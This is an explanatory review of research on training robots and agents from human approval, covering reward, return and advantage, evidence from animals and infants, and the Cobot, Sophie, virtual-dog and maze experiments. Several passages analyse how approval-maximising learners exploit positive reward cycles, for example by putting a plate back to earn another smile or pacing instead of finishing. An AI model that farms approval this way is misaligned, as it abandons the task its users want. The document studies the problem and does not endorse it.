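# Can Human Approval Serve as a General Source of Guidance for Robots?

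## What would it mean for a robot to learn from human approval?

A robot learns from human approval when it is trained on a person's judgement of what it did instead of a programmed measure of success. The person may show that judgement with a button press, a word of praise, a smile or a frown. This is a form of reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which systems improve through trial and feedback. Researchers have tried it on software agents and robots since about 2000. It is attractive because people judge the conduct of other people and machines all day long, and a robot that could learn from those judgements would need much less programming.

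Suppose a household robot is clearing the table after dinner. It reaches for a glass that still has some wine in it, and the woman who was about to drink from it winces and pulls it back. The next evening the robot waits until she has pushed her glass away, and she smiles. Her wince and smile contain most of what the robot needed to know, even though nobody wrote a rule about half-full glasses or pressed a button. To learn from them, the robot would have to notice her face, work out which of its movements she was reacting to (a problem known as credit assignment), decide whether she approved, and behave differently next time.

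### Reward, return and advantage

In reinforcement learning, the robot is in some state at each moment. The state includes whatever matters for the decision, such as where the glass is, how full it is, and whether a hand is near it. The robot then takes an action, such as reaching or waiting. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. The policy usually assigns probabilities to actions, so the robot might reach eight times in ten and wait the other two. After acting, the robot receives a reward, which is a number that rates how good what just happened was, and enters a new state.

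The robot aims to maximise the return, the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less. If the rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 one step from now counts as 9.

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard definitions of three more quantities that build on the return. The value of a state, V, is the return the robot can expect from that state if it keeps following its current policy. The action value, Q, is the return it can expect if it first takes a particular action and then follows the policy. The advantage, A = Q − V, is how much better or worse that action is than what the robot would do on average.

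In the wine glass example, taking the glass at once earns a reward of 4 (the table is clear, but the guest is cross) and ends the task. Waiting earns nothing now and 10 at the next step, for a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the robot takes the glass 80 per cent of the time, the state has a value of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 9 = 5, so waiting has an advantage of +4 and taking the glass has an advantage of −1. If the robot improves until it waits 90 per cent of the time, the value of the state rises to 8.5. The advantage of waiting then drops to +0.5 and the advantage of taking the glass to −4.5, because the robot's behaviour has changed while the rewards have stayed the same.

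Reward and value are easy to confuse. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, use honey to distinguish them. Eating honey is rewarding in itself, while opening the jar has value only because of what it leads to. The distinction matters when a robot learns from a person's expressions, because a smile at the waiting robot might stand for a reward, a value, or an advantage that shrinks as the robot gets better, and these call for different learning rules.

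### Why somebody has to supply the reward

Littman's 2015 review in *Nature*, *Reinforcement learning improves behaviour from evaluative feedback*, describes reinforcement learning as using experience and evaluative feedback to improve a system's decisions about how to behave. In the scheme above, the feedback comes from a reward function, the rule that assigns a reward to each event. If an engineer changes the function, the same learning algorithm will produce different behaviour. The difficulty then is where to get the function. Natural selection gave animals theirs. For a machine, a designer can write the function by hand, a search procedure can try many candidates and keep those that work, or an algorithm can infer one from demonstrations of good behaviour. A person can also watch the machine and give the rewards directly.

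Writing the reward function by hand is hard. If the robot earns one point for every item that reaches the sink, it will snatch full glasses. If the designer adds a penalty for full glasses, it will leave behind a half-drunk one that its owner finished with an hour ago. Each fix requires another, because the designer is trying to write a formula for good service, which no host has ever had to spell out. MacGlashan and colleagues observe that people's expectations of robots are high and often difficult to articulate, and they doubt that ordinary users will ever supply instructions as code. Users who can give instructions in plain words don't need to code, but they must still think of each rule before the robot gets it wrong.

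A sparse reward, which arrives only when the task succeeds, is easy to write but gives the learner very little information. A dense reward, which grades every step, teaches faster but takes much more work to design. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) compares both with rewards from a decoder that interpreted a person's brain responses. A simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and place it elsewhere without hitting an obstacle. It did significantly better with the decoded rewards than with the sparse reward, and about as well as with the dense one. The result comes from a simulator, but it shows that approval might provide the detail of a dense reward without the work of designing one.

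### Meant and unmeant signals

Approval signals differ in whether the person means to send them. Explicit feedback is a signal someone gives on purpose to teach or rate the robot, such as pressing a button marked "good" or saying "well done". Implicit feedback is a reaction the person would have shown anyway. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) give the examples of scowling at a robot vacuum cleaner and speaking sharply to an automatic door. They expect implicit feedback to carry less information per minute than deliberate teaching and to be harder to interpret, but it requires no extra work from the user.

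The line between deliberate teaching and mere reaction is not always sharp, since a person may wince involuntarily and then exaggerate it on purpose, but the distinction affects what a learner can reasonably infer. Someone who teaches on purpose has usually chosen the timing and strength of the signal with the learner in mind, while someone who merely reacts has not. Ho and colleagues give the example of a man whose friends cannot help laughing when he passes gas. They note that past the fourth grade such laughter is rarely meant as encouragement, so he would be wrong to interpret it that way.

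### The argument from abundance

The case for approval as a general source of guidance rests mainly on supply. Cui and colleagues call human reactions "abundant" and say that a robot could learn from them at no cost to the person. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. People react often to what robots do.
2. They react anyway, so the signals cost them no extra effort.
3. The reactions carry information about how good the robot's behaviour was.
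4. A learner can extract that information and improve by it.
5. All of this holds across tasks and across people.

These would imply that approval can guide robots in general. A source of guidance is general if it works for people, tasks and places that the robot did not encounter in training, without an engineer having to work out what the signals mean each time. A robot that has learned to read one owner's face during one chore has a useful source of guidance, but not yet a general one. A general source may still need to be combined with other sources of guidance.

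The premises are independent enough that evidence for one may not bear on the others. Researchers can test whether reactions are frequent by counting how often people smile, frown or speak at robots in homes and shops. Testing whether reactions take no extra effort requires comparing people who know they are teaching with people who do not, because someone who has to exaggerate a frown for the camera is making an effort. To test whether reactions carry information, a researcher can show judges only the person's face and ask how well the robot did. Accurate answers would be strong evidence that they do, but inaccurate answers would be weaker evidence that they don't, since a computer might detect movements that the judges miss. Showing that a robot can extract this information requires a training experiment in which the robot gets better at its task, which is a harder test than labelling expressions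 correctly. Only a study that changes the person, the task or the setting between training and test can show whether the method generalizes.

Much of the evidence that people often express approval or disapproval comes from their interactions with other people. Ho and colleagues open with parents who scold, bosses who hand out bonuses and lovers who pout, and conclude that humans rarely miss a chance to reward or punish each other. *Value Internalization* (2024) describes children's interactions with their caretakers as rich in praise, smiles, laughs, correction and comparison. Neither observation establishes how often people would respond this way to a robot, particularly one they have had at home for a year and no longer find interesting.

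The abundance of human reactions matters to the argument mainly because it makes up for noise. Suppose that a robot reads a reaction correctly only 60 per cent of the time. A single reading is barely better than a coin toss, but the majority verdict of 101 independent readings of the same behaviour is right about 98 per cent of the time. This gain depends on the readings being independent. If a woman at a table smiles out of politeness whenever the robot comes near, a hundred smiles are no more informative than one, and the robot will only become more confident in its mistake. More reactions therefore reduce random error but not systematic error, so the other premises depend on the premise about information.

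### What trained animals prove

Supporters of the idea can point to animals, which already learn in a similar way. MacGlashan and colleagues call animal training an "existence proof", an example showing that something is possible. Using only simple positive and negative signals, trainers have taught animals to guide blind people, find mines in the ocean, and detect explosives and cancer. They did this without writing a reward function or being able to explain the tasks to the animals.

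That is good evidence that a stream of plain evaluations can teach complicated behaviour. It is weaker evidence that approval can, because the signal in these cases is explicit, the trainer is often an expert, and in many cases the reward includes food. Experiments that separate food from praise have had mixed results. In *Social interaction can function as a reinforcer for dogs*, Feuerbacher, Togher and Friedel (2023) had owners hold out a hand for their dog to touch with its nose. In some sessions the owner petted and praised the dog for 30 seconds after each touch, and in others the touch had no consequence. Five of the seven dogs clearly touched the hand more often for petting and praise. Four seconds of petting and praise also worked for most dogs. When the researchers added food to the comparison, two of the three dogs tested were already close to the maximum of ten touches a session,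 which left little room for food to increase the number. The third touched the hand twice as often for food, and all three responded faster for it.

*Shut up and pet me!* (2015) found that dogs spent no more time near a person who praised them without petting them than near one who did not interact with them at all. It concludes that vocal praise probably has to be specifically conditioned before it attracts dogs. Brain scans by the neuroscientist Gregory Berns and his team, however, suggest that praise does matter to dogs. According to the American Kennel Club's *Do Dogs Prefer Praise or Food*, most of the dogs in the scanner responded about equally to a toy that signalled praise and a toy that signalled a piece of hot dog, while four favoured the praise and two the food. In a later test of choice, the dogs with the strongest response to praise went to their owners 80 to 90 per cent of the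 time, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Does your dog love you more than her dinner bowl?*. But these pets had lived with their owners' praise for years, so they may have learned to care about it.

A dog already has hunger, a liking for touch and a brain that learns from both. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes how dopamine helps to change the connections between the cortex and the striatum, a deeper region involved in choice, in a network that approximates a reinforcement-learning algorithm. An engineer can give a robot the algorithm, but the robot has nothing that makes "good boy" or a pat count as good. Someone has to build the link from signal to reward, either as a button with a number attached or as a reaction mapping, a trained model that estimates reward from a recorded human reaction.

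The animal case also depends heavily on the human trainer. Ho and colleagues looked for animals that teach each other through reward and punishment and found surprisingly few. In one of the rare quantitative studies, macaque mothers puckered their lips at their infants to coax them into walking, but the coaxed infants walked significantly more than the others in only one of twelve weeks. Animals learn readily from rewards, but it takes a human trainer to arrange rewards that teach something complicated, and a family that glances up from dinner at a robot isn't doing that.

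### What infants prove

Infants are a closer comparison to the robot at the table, since they respond to faces without being given a biscuit. Developmental psychologists use the term social referencing for when a child who is unsure what to do checks another person's expression before deciding. In the best-known demonstration, Sorce, Emde and colleagues (*Maternal Emotional Signaling*, 1985) placed 12-month-old crawlers on a "visual cliff", a table with an apparent 30-centimetre drop under safety glass. The mother stood at the far side and silently held one expression for up to two minutes. When she showed joy, 74 per cent of the infants crossed, compared with 73 per cent for interest, 11 per cent for anger and none for fear. When the drop was only a few centimetres, nearly three quarters of infants never looked at the adult, and those who looked and saw fear crossed anyway, according to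 I-LABS's *Visual Cliff Experiment*.

Later work makes those numbers look less reliable. *When Infants Take Mothers' Advice* (Tamis-LeMonda, Adolph and colleagues, 2008) cites a 1987 study with a slightly smaller drop, where 63 per cent of infants stayed put although their mothers looked pleased. It also cites a 2004 study where infants took an average of 215 seconds to cross towards a positive face, longer than the original trials lasted. *Decisions at the Brink* (Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph, 2016) describes faults in the original design. Each infant had a single trial, 40 per cent dropped out, and most did not look at their mothers before setting off. Of the 17 infants in the fear condition, 11 went over the brink before retreating, and would have fallen if the glass had not been there.

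A test without glass provides better evidence. Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues tested 24 infants aged 18 months, first measuring which slopes each child could walk down safely, which were too steep, and which were borderline. The mothers then encouraged or discouraged walking as they naturally would, with words, gestures and facial expressions, while an experimenter stood by to catch the child. The infants ignored encouragement on risky slopes and discouragement on safe ones, but followed their mothers' advice on borderline slopes. Karasik and colleagues describe a related experiment in which slippery Teflon soles made shallow slopes uncertain too, and infants began to defer to their mothers there.

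So a person's expression can change what a learner does, at once and without any material reward, which counts in favour of the abundance argument. But these infants treated the mother's signal as advice to weigh against what they could see and feel for themselves, rather than simply maximising smiles. This weighing takes practice. When their mothers encouraged them, 12-month-olds who had only just begun to walk went over the edge of a 50-degree slope, far too steep to walk down, on 75 per cent of trials. They still went on more than half when their mothers told them not to. Crawlers of the same age refused, so experience of walking made more difference than age. A robot with a poor grasp of its own abilities would be in the same position as the new walkers, and reading faces better would not help it much.

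Evolution also prepares animals to learn certain reactions from others. *Social cognition* notes that infant monkeys soon fear snakes after watching another monkey show fear of one, but they do not learn to fear flowers this way. Human infants first learn from their mothers and only later from strangers. The skill still takes time to develop. *Emotional Movement Kinematics Guide Twelve‐Month‐Olds' Visual, but Not Manual, Exploration* (2025) describes an experiment in which 12-month-olds avoided a toy after seeing an actor react badly to it, but 10-month-olds did not. Some reactions remain ambiguous at any age, because a frightened face may reflect something about the object or about the person, such as a phobia, and the viewer needs other knowledge to tell which.

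Older children also carry on with an approved behaviour after the approval stops, which a reward-maximiser would not do. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment in which children received stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. One month and three months after the rewards ended, both groups were still eating more of it than children who had received no reward. This is odd on the standard account of reinforcement learning, in which an action that is no longer rewarded should lose its value and fade. Ho and colleagues argue that children take praise as information about what is worth doing, and may come to like the thing for its own sake. A robot that only tries to maximise smiles has no reason to leave the wine glass alone once the woman has left the room.

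## How do people reward a machine they are training?

The children who went on eating their vegetables seem to have taken praise as information about what was worth doing. Adults who train a machine often intend their rewards the same way, but a standard learning algorithm treats a reward as something to collect. Since 2000, researchers have given hundreds of people a slider, a pair of keys or a typed command for rewarding a machine, and recorded how they used it. Nearly all of this feedback was explicit, so it is weak evidence about the smiles and frowns people show without thinking, but better evidence about what they mean by their approval and how long they keep giving it.

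### One agent and 254 trainers

The experiment with the most trainers took place in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where users gather in shared rooms and act by typing verbs such as "comfort" or "hug". *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes a program with its own account there. The program, also called Cobot, spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public room that usually held between five and twenty users. Every few minutes it picked one of nine actions, which included staying silent, quoting the sports pages, starting a word game known as a roll call, and introducing two users to each other. Anyone in the room could train it by typing "reward" or "punish", which the program applied to its latest action. Hugs and spanks also counted, at a lower weight, because users already expressed approval and disapproval that way.

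Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions, and 254 users rewarded or punished 3,171 of them, about one in twenty. Users seldom graded Cobot even though they often interacted with it. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006), in *Cobot in LambdaMOO*, report that after Cobot began to answer questions about who talked to whom, users directed more than 50 of every 1,000 events in the Living Room at it, over twice as many as at the next most popular resident.

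The grading was also uneven. Of the 254 users, 218 gave 20 events or fewer and 15 gave 50 or more. One of them, called User M, gave 594, nearly a fifth of the total. The researchers had expected a few enthusiasts, so they had Cobot learn a separate policy for each user and mix the policies of whoever was in the room. For most users the learned policy stayed close to random choice, but for User M, Cobot learned to choose roll calls 99 per cent of the time. For another keen trainer, User S, it learned to comment on the social life of the room 38 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent under random choice. Its behaviour shifted towards these two users' tastes when they came in and back again when they left.

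Approval therefore worked when one person supplied a lot of it. The abundance argument holds only if approval also works when many people each supply a little, and Cobot is a discouraging case. Twenty judgements spread over nine actions leave about two for each, which is too few to average out a joke or a mistake. Some users, for example, mistakenly rewarded Cobot for answering a question, which was not one of the nine actions, and the program credited the reward to the last action it had chosen.

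### Hints and encouragement

Cobot's users mostly trained it in passing. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal gave people a definite task and watched them closely. Eighteen participants played a computer game in which they had to teach a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Sophie could move between a shelf, a table and an oven, and could pick up, put down or use five objects, giving about 10,000 possible states. Players dragged the mouse up or down to send a reward between −1 and +1. The robot learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the action value Q of each option from experience and prefers the highest. Players earned between 5 and 10 dollars depending on how well Sophie baked alone, and 17 of the 18 taught it the task.

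Players could also reward a particular object by clicking on it. The instructions described every reward as feedback, but many players used object rewards to show Sophie what to do next. The clearest case is a reward for the empty bowl when it stood unused on the shelf Sophie was facing. There was nothing about the bowl to praise, so the reward could only mean "pick this up". Fifteen of the 18 players rewarded the empty bowl or the empty baking tray in this way. Eight players gave fewer than half of their object rewards for the object Sophie had last used. Some object rewards may have come from confusion, since a number of players said afterwards that they had not understood what an object reward meant.

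Q-learning cannot represent a hint because it credits each reward to what has just happened. If Sophie has just put down the eggs and the player rewards the bowl, the algorithm raises its estimate of the value of putting down the eggs. Similarly, if the woman at the dinner table smiled and nodded towards her empty plate to invite the robot to take it, the robot could become more likely to repeat whatever it had just been doing.

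Thomaz and Breazeal later added a separate channel for hints. According to a summary by MacQuarrie (2012), Sophie needed 39 per cent fewer actions to learn the task when players could guide it as well as judge it. In another version, Sophie looked at an object before acting, and looked for longer when it was less certain. Players then gave more guidance when Sophie was uncertain and less when it was not. *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, 2006), which draws on follow-up studies with 200 people, concludes that a learner gets better instruction when it makes its internal state visible. So people are willing to adapt to the machine, provided they can see what it needs. Players also adapted in the original game, where many stopped giving object rewards because they learned that these made no difference.

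Players also favoured praise, with 69.8 per cent of their rewards positive on average. Most already did so in the first quarter of the session, when Sophie was still getting things wrong, so its improvement cannot explain the preference. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that players may have been trying to encourage Sophie, or felt bad about punishing it. Several players said they believed it would learn better from positive feedback. Punishment may also have seemed useless, since a Q-learner does not visibly react to it.

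Later versions of the game, as MacQuarrie describes them, give both explanations some support. When players could aim a reward at Sophie itself instead of at the kitchen, the numbers of positive and negative rewards evened out, as one would expect if some of the earlier praise had been encouragement. When Sophie responded to punishment by undoing its last action, players felt less ignored and the robot learned faster. These results come from a short summary that omits the underlying counts, so the size of either effect is uncertain.

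The robot's appearance may also matter. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, had 14 people judge recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy to a target. Half of the attempts failed. The robot's head was a screen showing either a plain face or a cute one with large, low-set eyes. Participants pressed the key for "good" 1.71 times as often as the key for "bad" when the face was plain, and 2.65 times as often when it was cute. With so few participants, the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.061), so it remains unclear whether cuteness has an effect. Pressing "good" more often than "bad" doesn't prove that people were lenient either, since they could press a key at any point and a failed attempt may have begun well. But many participants seemed to feel for both robots, and some remarked that the robot was "trying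 his best". Eggers and colleagues also cite a clearer case of leniency from an experiment by Knox and Stone, in which 17 per cent of participants kept praising a program that played Tetris terribly.

Whether an overly generous trainer does harm depends on the task. Suppose a trainer gives the robot 0.5 more reward than it deserves at every step. If the task never ends, this bonus raises the value of every policy by the same amount, so the robot's choices do not change. If the task does end, finishing it also ends the bonuses. With a discount factor of 0.9, a bonus of 0.5 per step for ever is worth 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 5, while clearing the last plate for a reward of 4, plus one final bonus, is worth only 4.5. The robot would therefore do better to leave the plate and keep collecting bonuses. Because the error is systematic, more feedback from the same trainer would not correct it.

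Eggers and colleagues tried a correction that turns some of an over-generous trainer's praise into blame. It worked somewhat better than the unmodified algorithm in a small simulated maze. But it identifies over-generous trainers by comparing their feedback with a programmed reward, and a designer who had a good programmed reward would have little need for the trainer.

### The same step judged three ways

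A trainer with no such bias could still give the same action different marks on different days. MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people do this. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing the green ones. After each step, the participant moved a slider that ran from a mild electric shock and scolding, through "do nothing", to praise and treats. The researchers coded the answers from −50 to 50.

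The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. The dog then made three trips from the same starting point. It behaved as described on the first two, but on the third it always behaved like an alright dog, whatever it had done before. The researchers compared the feedback for the first step of that third trip.

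| The dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

All three groups saw the dog take the same step, from the same square, towards the same goal. On average, people who had watched the dog trample the green squares mildly praised the step, and everyone else disapproved of it. The three averages should have been about equal if people rated a step only by how good it was, or by whether it belonged to the correct route. The participants were judging the step against what they had come to expect of the dog, which is called policy-dependent feedback.

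The advantage, introduced earlier as A = Q − V, has the same property. Suppose the shortest route is worth 10, the detour 6 and the walk across the green 0, and the first step commits the dog to a route. Starting the detour then has an advantage of 6 − 0 = +6 for a dog that normally tramples the green, 6 − 6 = 0 for one that normally takes the detour, and 6 − 10 = −4 for one that normally takes the shortest route. MacGlashan and colleagues argue on these grounds that the advantage is a good model of human feedback.

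The advantage fits these results only partly. It predicts roughly neutral feedback for the dog that had been alright all along, but that dog got the harshest average of the three. The difference between the alright and good groups was not statistically reliable, so their order may be due to chance, but both averages were clearly below zero. Perhaps people lose patience with a dog that repeats a mistake, or keep the ideal route in mind alongside the dog's record. Individual answers varied a lot, with standard deviations above 20 in every group. The experiment shows that the learner's past can change the sign of the feedback, but not that people compute anything as exact as an advantage.

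Judging a learner against its past performance is a sensible way to teach. A parent praises a toddler who gets most of the soup into her mouth, but would not praise a ten-year-old for it. MacGlashan and colleagues call this policy shaping. The trainer rewards an imperfect action while it is an improvement, and punishes it once the learner can do better. They also describe differential feedback, in which the trainer responds more strongly to larger improvements or lapses. These strategies let a person guide a learner at every stage, without waiting for a perfect performance to reward.

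Changing standards cause trouble for a robot that treats all its stored feedback as equally valid. If the family smiled during the first month whenever the robot put a plate down without breaking it, those smiles would still count in favour of putting plates on the sofa. The benefit of collecting many reactions, as in the example of the 101 readings, assumed that all of them measured the same thing, but reactions to a clumsy robot measure something different from reactions to a competent one, even when the action is identical.

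### Reinforcement or communication?

People who praise a half-right step must expect the learner to understand that the praise is provisional. This raises the more general question of what trainers think a reward does. They might think of it as a treat that the learner will try to get more of, or as a message that the learner did the right thing. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, by Ho, Littman and colleagues, describes an experiment set up so that these two ideas lead to different behaviour.

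They first defined two imaginary learners. A reward-maximising learner chooses the action with the highest expected total feedback over the long run, as in standard reinforcement learning. An action-feedback learner uses only the response to the action itself, and treats a positive response as "correct" and a negative one as "incorrect". If the discount factor is low enough, the two learners behave alike, because the reward-maximising learner gives little weight to future feedback. They can behave differently when it gives future feedback more weight and finds a positive cycle, a sequence of actions that leads back to its starting point with a net gain in reward.

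Suppose a dog's owner wants it to walk up the garden path to the house and stay off the flower beds. The owner praises each step along the path and scolds each step into the flower beds. A reward-maximising dog might walk most of the way up the path, cut back through the flowers despite the scolding, and start again. If each round trip brings two scoldings worth −0.5 each and then four praises worth +0.5 each, the net gain without discounting is +1. Discounting shrinks the later praises more than the earlier scoldings, but the loop still yields a net gain whenever the discount factor is above about 0.79. An action-feedback dog would never repeat the loop, because it would take the first scolding as a reason to stay off the flower beds.

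To prevent the loop, an owner who expected the dog to maximise reward would have to punish the way back at least as much as they had rewarded the way out. Ho and colleagues tested whether people do this. In their first experiment, 39 online participants gave feedback on all 24 possible moves on a small grid, each made by a different virtual dog. The scale again ran from a mild shock, here coded as −1, to treats, coded as +1. The researchers added up each participant's feedback around one six-step loop. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 participants.

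When asked afterwards, 92 per cent of participants said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, so most had not assumed that dogs ignore the future. Their feedback still let a reward-maximising dog gain reward by repeating the loop. When the researchers grouped participants by their pattern of feedback, 17 closely matched the action-feedback model, rewarding correct moves and punishing incorrect ones. Another 17 rewarded the dog for being anywhere on the path, even when it was walking away from the house, so a reward-maximising dog could have kept collecting rewards by pacing up and down. Only one of the 39 participants gave feedback that suited a reward-maximiser.

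The second experiment tested whether people behave differently with a single dog that they can watch improve. Each of the 37 participants trained one dog over eight "days" of a game. The dog moved at random for two days, then improved, and walked to the house perfectly on days six and seven. On day eight it went round the loop. Participants' ratings of the dog's ability closely matched the skill the researchers had programmed, with an average correlation of 0.93. Even so, 24 of the 37 gave the loop a net positive reward, with an average total of +0.67.

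That is a smaller majority than in the first experiment, and the loop might not have lasted long. The dog's moves were fixed in advance and it completed the loop only once, so nobody had to decide how to respond to a dog that kept circling for treats. An attentive owner would probably stop rewarding it. Still, a robot that maximises approval could find such loops faster than a family notices them. For instance, it could clear a plate for a smile, put it back for a slight frown, and clear it again.

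The results are strong evidence against the idea that people give rewards as if they were training a reward-maximiser. They support reward as communication, but not the simplest version of it. An action-feedback trainer would punish every detour because it is not the correct route, but participants in MacGlashan and colleagues' study praised a dog for taking a detour if it had done worse before. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not fully explain why some people rewarded any step on the path, or why rewards shrank as the dog improved. People seem to use rewards to mean something closer to "that's better" than "that is correct", so a robot needs to know what the person was comparing its behaviour with to interpret a reward.

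### Why feedback fades

Those shrinking rewards are part of a wider pattern. In the eight-day experiment, participants gave smaller, though still positive, rewards for correct steps as the days went on. Cobot's average reward per action also fell over its five months. Cobot had learned the preferences of Users M and S well, even though a falling average would mean that the learner was getting worse in most reinforcement learning. Both users gave less feedback over time. Total feedback across all users, counting both rewards and punishments, fell too, so people had not simply switched from praise to blame.

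Isbell and colleagues give two reasons why feedback faded. LambdaMOO users valued novelty, and a feature that delighted them at first could later irritate them. Once Cobot behaved as a user wished, the user also felt no need to keep rewarding it or to punish the occasional mistake. MacGlashan and colleagues describe the same two explanations more generally, as trainer fatigue and policy-dependent feedback. Under the second explanation, feedback should fade because the advantage shrinks as the robot learns. In the wine glass example, the advantage of waiting fell from +4 to +0.5 as the robot came to wait nearly every time, and it would reach zero if the robot always waited.

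If feedback fades because people are tired or bored, it should decline whatever the learner does. If it fades because they are satisfied, it should recover as soon as the learner slips or meets a new situation. Neither Cobot nor the eight-day experiment can separate these explanations, because time and the learner's skill mostly increased together. The experiment with a virtual dog that had three different pasts provides some evidence for satisfaction, because all of the trainers were on their third trip when they rated the crucial step, and fatigue can hardly explain the difference in their ratings. But the experiment required a response after every step, so it did not measure whether people would have stopped on their own.

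Sophie's players, by contrast, increased their rewards per action over the first three quarters of training, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected feedback to tail off. By the third quarter, many players were giving about one reward for every action. In interviews, players said they gave more because they had realised that their feedback was working, even though Sophie did not respond to it at once. They were also paid for a single session with a learner that had not yet mastered the task, whereas Cobot's users were unpaid and had no set end point. People seem to keep giving feedback while they can see that it makes a difference and that there is still something to fix. Both conditions will seldom hold for a household robot that works well.

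Fading feedback makes silence hard to interpret. If a robot counts silence as zero, it will receive less reward as it gets better, and may abandon good behaviour to look for something that still gets praise. If it treats feedback as an advantage instead, it can take silence as a sign to carry on. But a user may be silent because they are satisfied, bored or out of the room, and only a satisfied user is endorsing what the robot does.

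One response is to give trainers a reason to stay involved, which Li and colleagues have tried to do by showing them how well the agent is performing or how uncertain it is about its actions. Such a display could bring in more feedback without improving its quality. Trainers may work on whatever number they can see, and they could reduce the agent's uncertainty without teaching it the task. The display also turns the person back into a deliberate teacher who has to attend to the robot, while the abundance argument rests on the robot not needing that attention.

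## How can approval be turned into behaviour?

A designer has to decide what praise, blame and silence mean before a robot can learn from them. A press of the "good" button could be a reward to collect, a sample of what the person will approve of in future, a clue about which action is right, or a comment on whether the robot is improving. Each interpretation leads to a different learning algorithm and a different idea of a good robot, so the same feedback can produce a robot that finishes clearing the table or one that never does.

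### Approval as a reward to maximise

The simplest design replaces the programmed reward with the person's feedback and leaves the rest of reinforcement learning unchanged. The robot's goal is then to collect as much approval as possible over the long run. The earlier example of the last plate showed how an overly generous trainer can keep such a robot from finishing a task. A trainer whose feedback looks reasonable can also keep it from finishing.

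Suppose the robot is carrying the last plate and stands one step from the sink. Putting the plate in the sink earns +2 and ends the task. Stepping away earns −0.5, and stepping back towards the sink earns +1. With a discount factor of 0.95, finishing at once is worth 2. Going back and forth for ever is worth

−0.5 + 0.95 × 1 + 0.95² × (−0.5) + 0.95³ × 1 + … = (−0.5 + 0.95) ÷ (1 − 0.9025) ≈ 4.6

The division is needed because each pair of steps repeats the last pair, discounted by 0.95² = 0.9025. Since 4.6 is more than 2, the robot never finishes. If the discount factor falls below about 0.90, the later rounds count for so little that finishing becomes the better choice. The person frowned at the wrong step, smiled at the right one and smiled most at the finish, yet still created a positive reward cycle like the one in the garden path experiment.

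Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, measured how often trainers create such cycles and how learners respond to them. They had noticed that researchers who used human feedback tended to choose short-sighted learners. Designers who program a reward rarely set the discount factor below 0.9, but Cobot's was 0.7 and Sophie's was 0.75. A controller for a prosthetic arm used 0.99, but its time steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13 per cent of its full value.

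Knox and Stone's first test used a simulated car that has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough speed to reach the top. Nineteen people had already trained such a car, and the researchers had a statistical model of each person's feedback. They let a new learner maximise the feedback each model predicted. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible result, in which the car never reached the top within the 400-step limit. With 0.99, 18 of the 19 did. For every model, the learner collected more predicted approval per attempt at a discount factor of 1, where the car never reached the top, than at 0.

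This test has a weakness, because the 19 people had trained a learner with a discount factor of 0 and might have given different feedback to a far-sighted one. Knox and Stone therefore ran an experiment in which people trained the same learner that was being tested. They asked workers on Mechanical Turk to teach a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares by pressing one key to reward it and another to punish it. Each person trained a learner with one of five discount factors, and a session ended when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

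The robots did worse as the discount factor rose, and the difference between 0 and 1 was statistically significant (p = 0.0006). Of the 42 trainers, 35 gave feedback that created at least one cycle of actions with a positive total reward, which a learner with a discount factor of 1 would repeat forever. Trainers tried to adapt. Most of those with a discount factor of 0.99 or 1 punished more than they rewarded, and one trainer at 0.9 remarked that only the punishment key seemed to work. But half of the trainers who mostly punished had still created such a cycle.

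A trainer could get rid of cycles by punishing every step. The robot would then try to end the task as quickly as possible, which works if success is the only way to end it. If dropping the plate also ends the task and takes fewer steps than walking to the sink, the robot will drop the plate. Knox and Stone rejected this solution because it leaves the trainer unable to indicate which ending is good.

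They had more success with a task that never ends. In the plate example, suppose that whenever the robot finishes, someone hands it another plate one step from the sink. Finishing earns +2 and returns the robot to its starting position in one step. Stepping away and back takes two steps to return there and earns −0.5 and then +1, so the robot should finish at any discount factor below 1. Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment with 107 people and sent the robot back to the start each time it found the water. Success no longer depended on the discount factor, provided it was below 1.

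Far-sighted learners also coped better with changes to the task. Knox and Stone took the robots that had learned to reach the water reliably and started them from ten different squares off their usual route. Of the 19 with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 found the water from every square. When an obstacle blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 found a way round it, compared with 1 of 14 at a discount factor of 0.9 and none at lower values. The far-sighted robots had apparently learned where the trainer wanted them to go as well as which step to take in each square. A general source of guidance would need to teach goals in this way, because an owner cannot approve or disapprove of every step in every room.

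That success depended on the maze being small. The learner recalculated the value of all 30 squares about 40 times per step, which would be impossible for a robot in a real kitchen. When Knox and Stone used a planner that mostly considered places near the robot, the average time to first reach the water rose from 93 steps to 272. They suspect that praise was again the cause, because it raised the value of squares the robot had visited while unvisited squares stayed at zero, which gave the robot little reason to explore.

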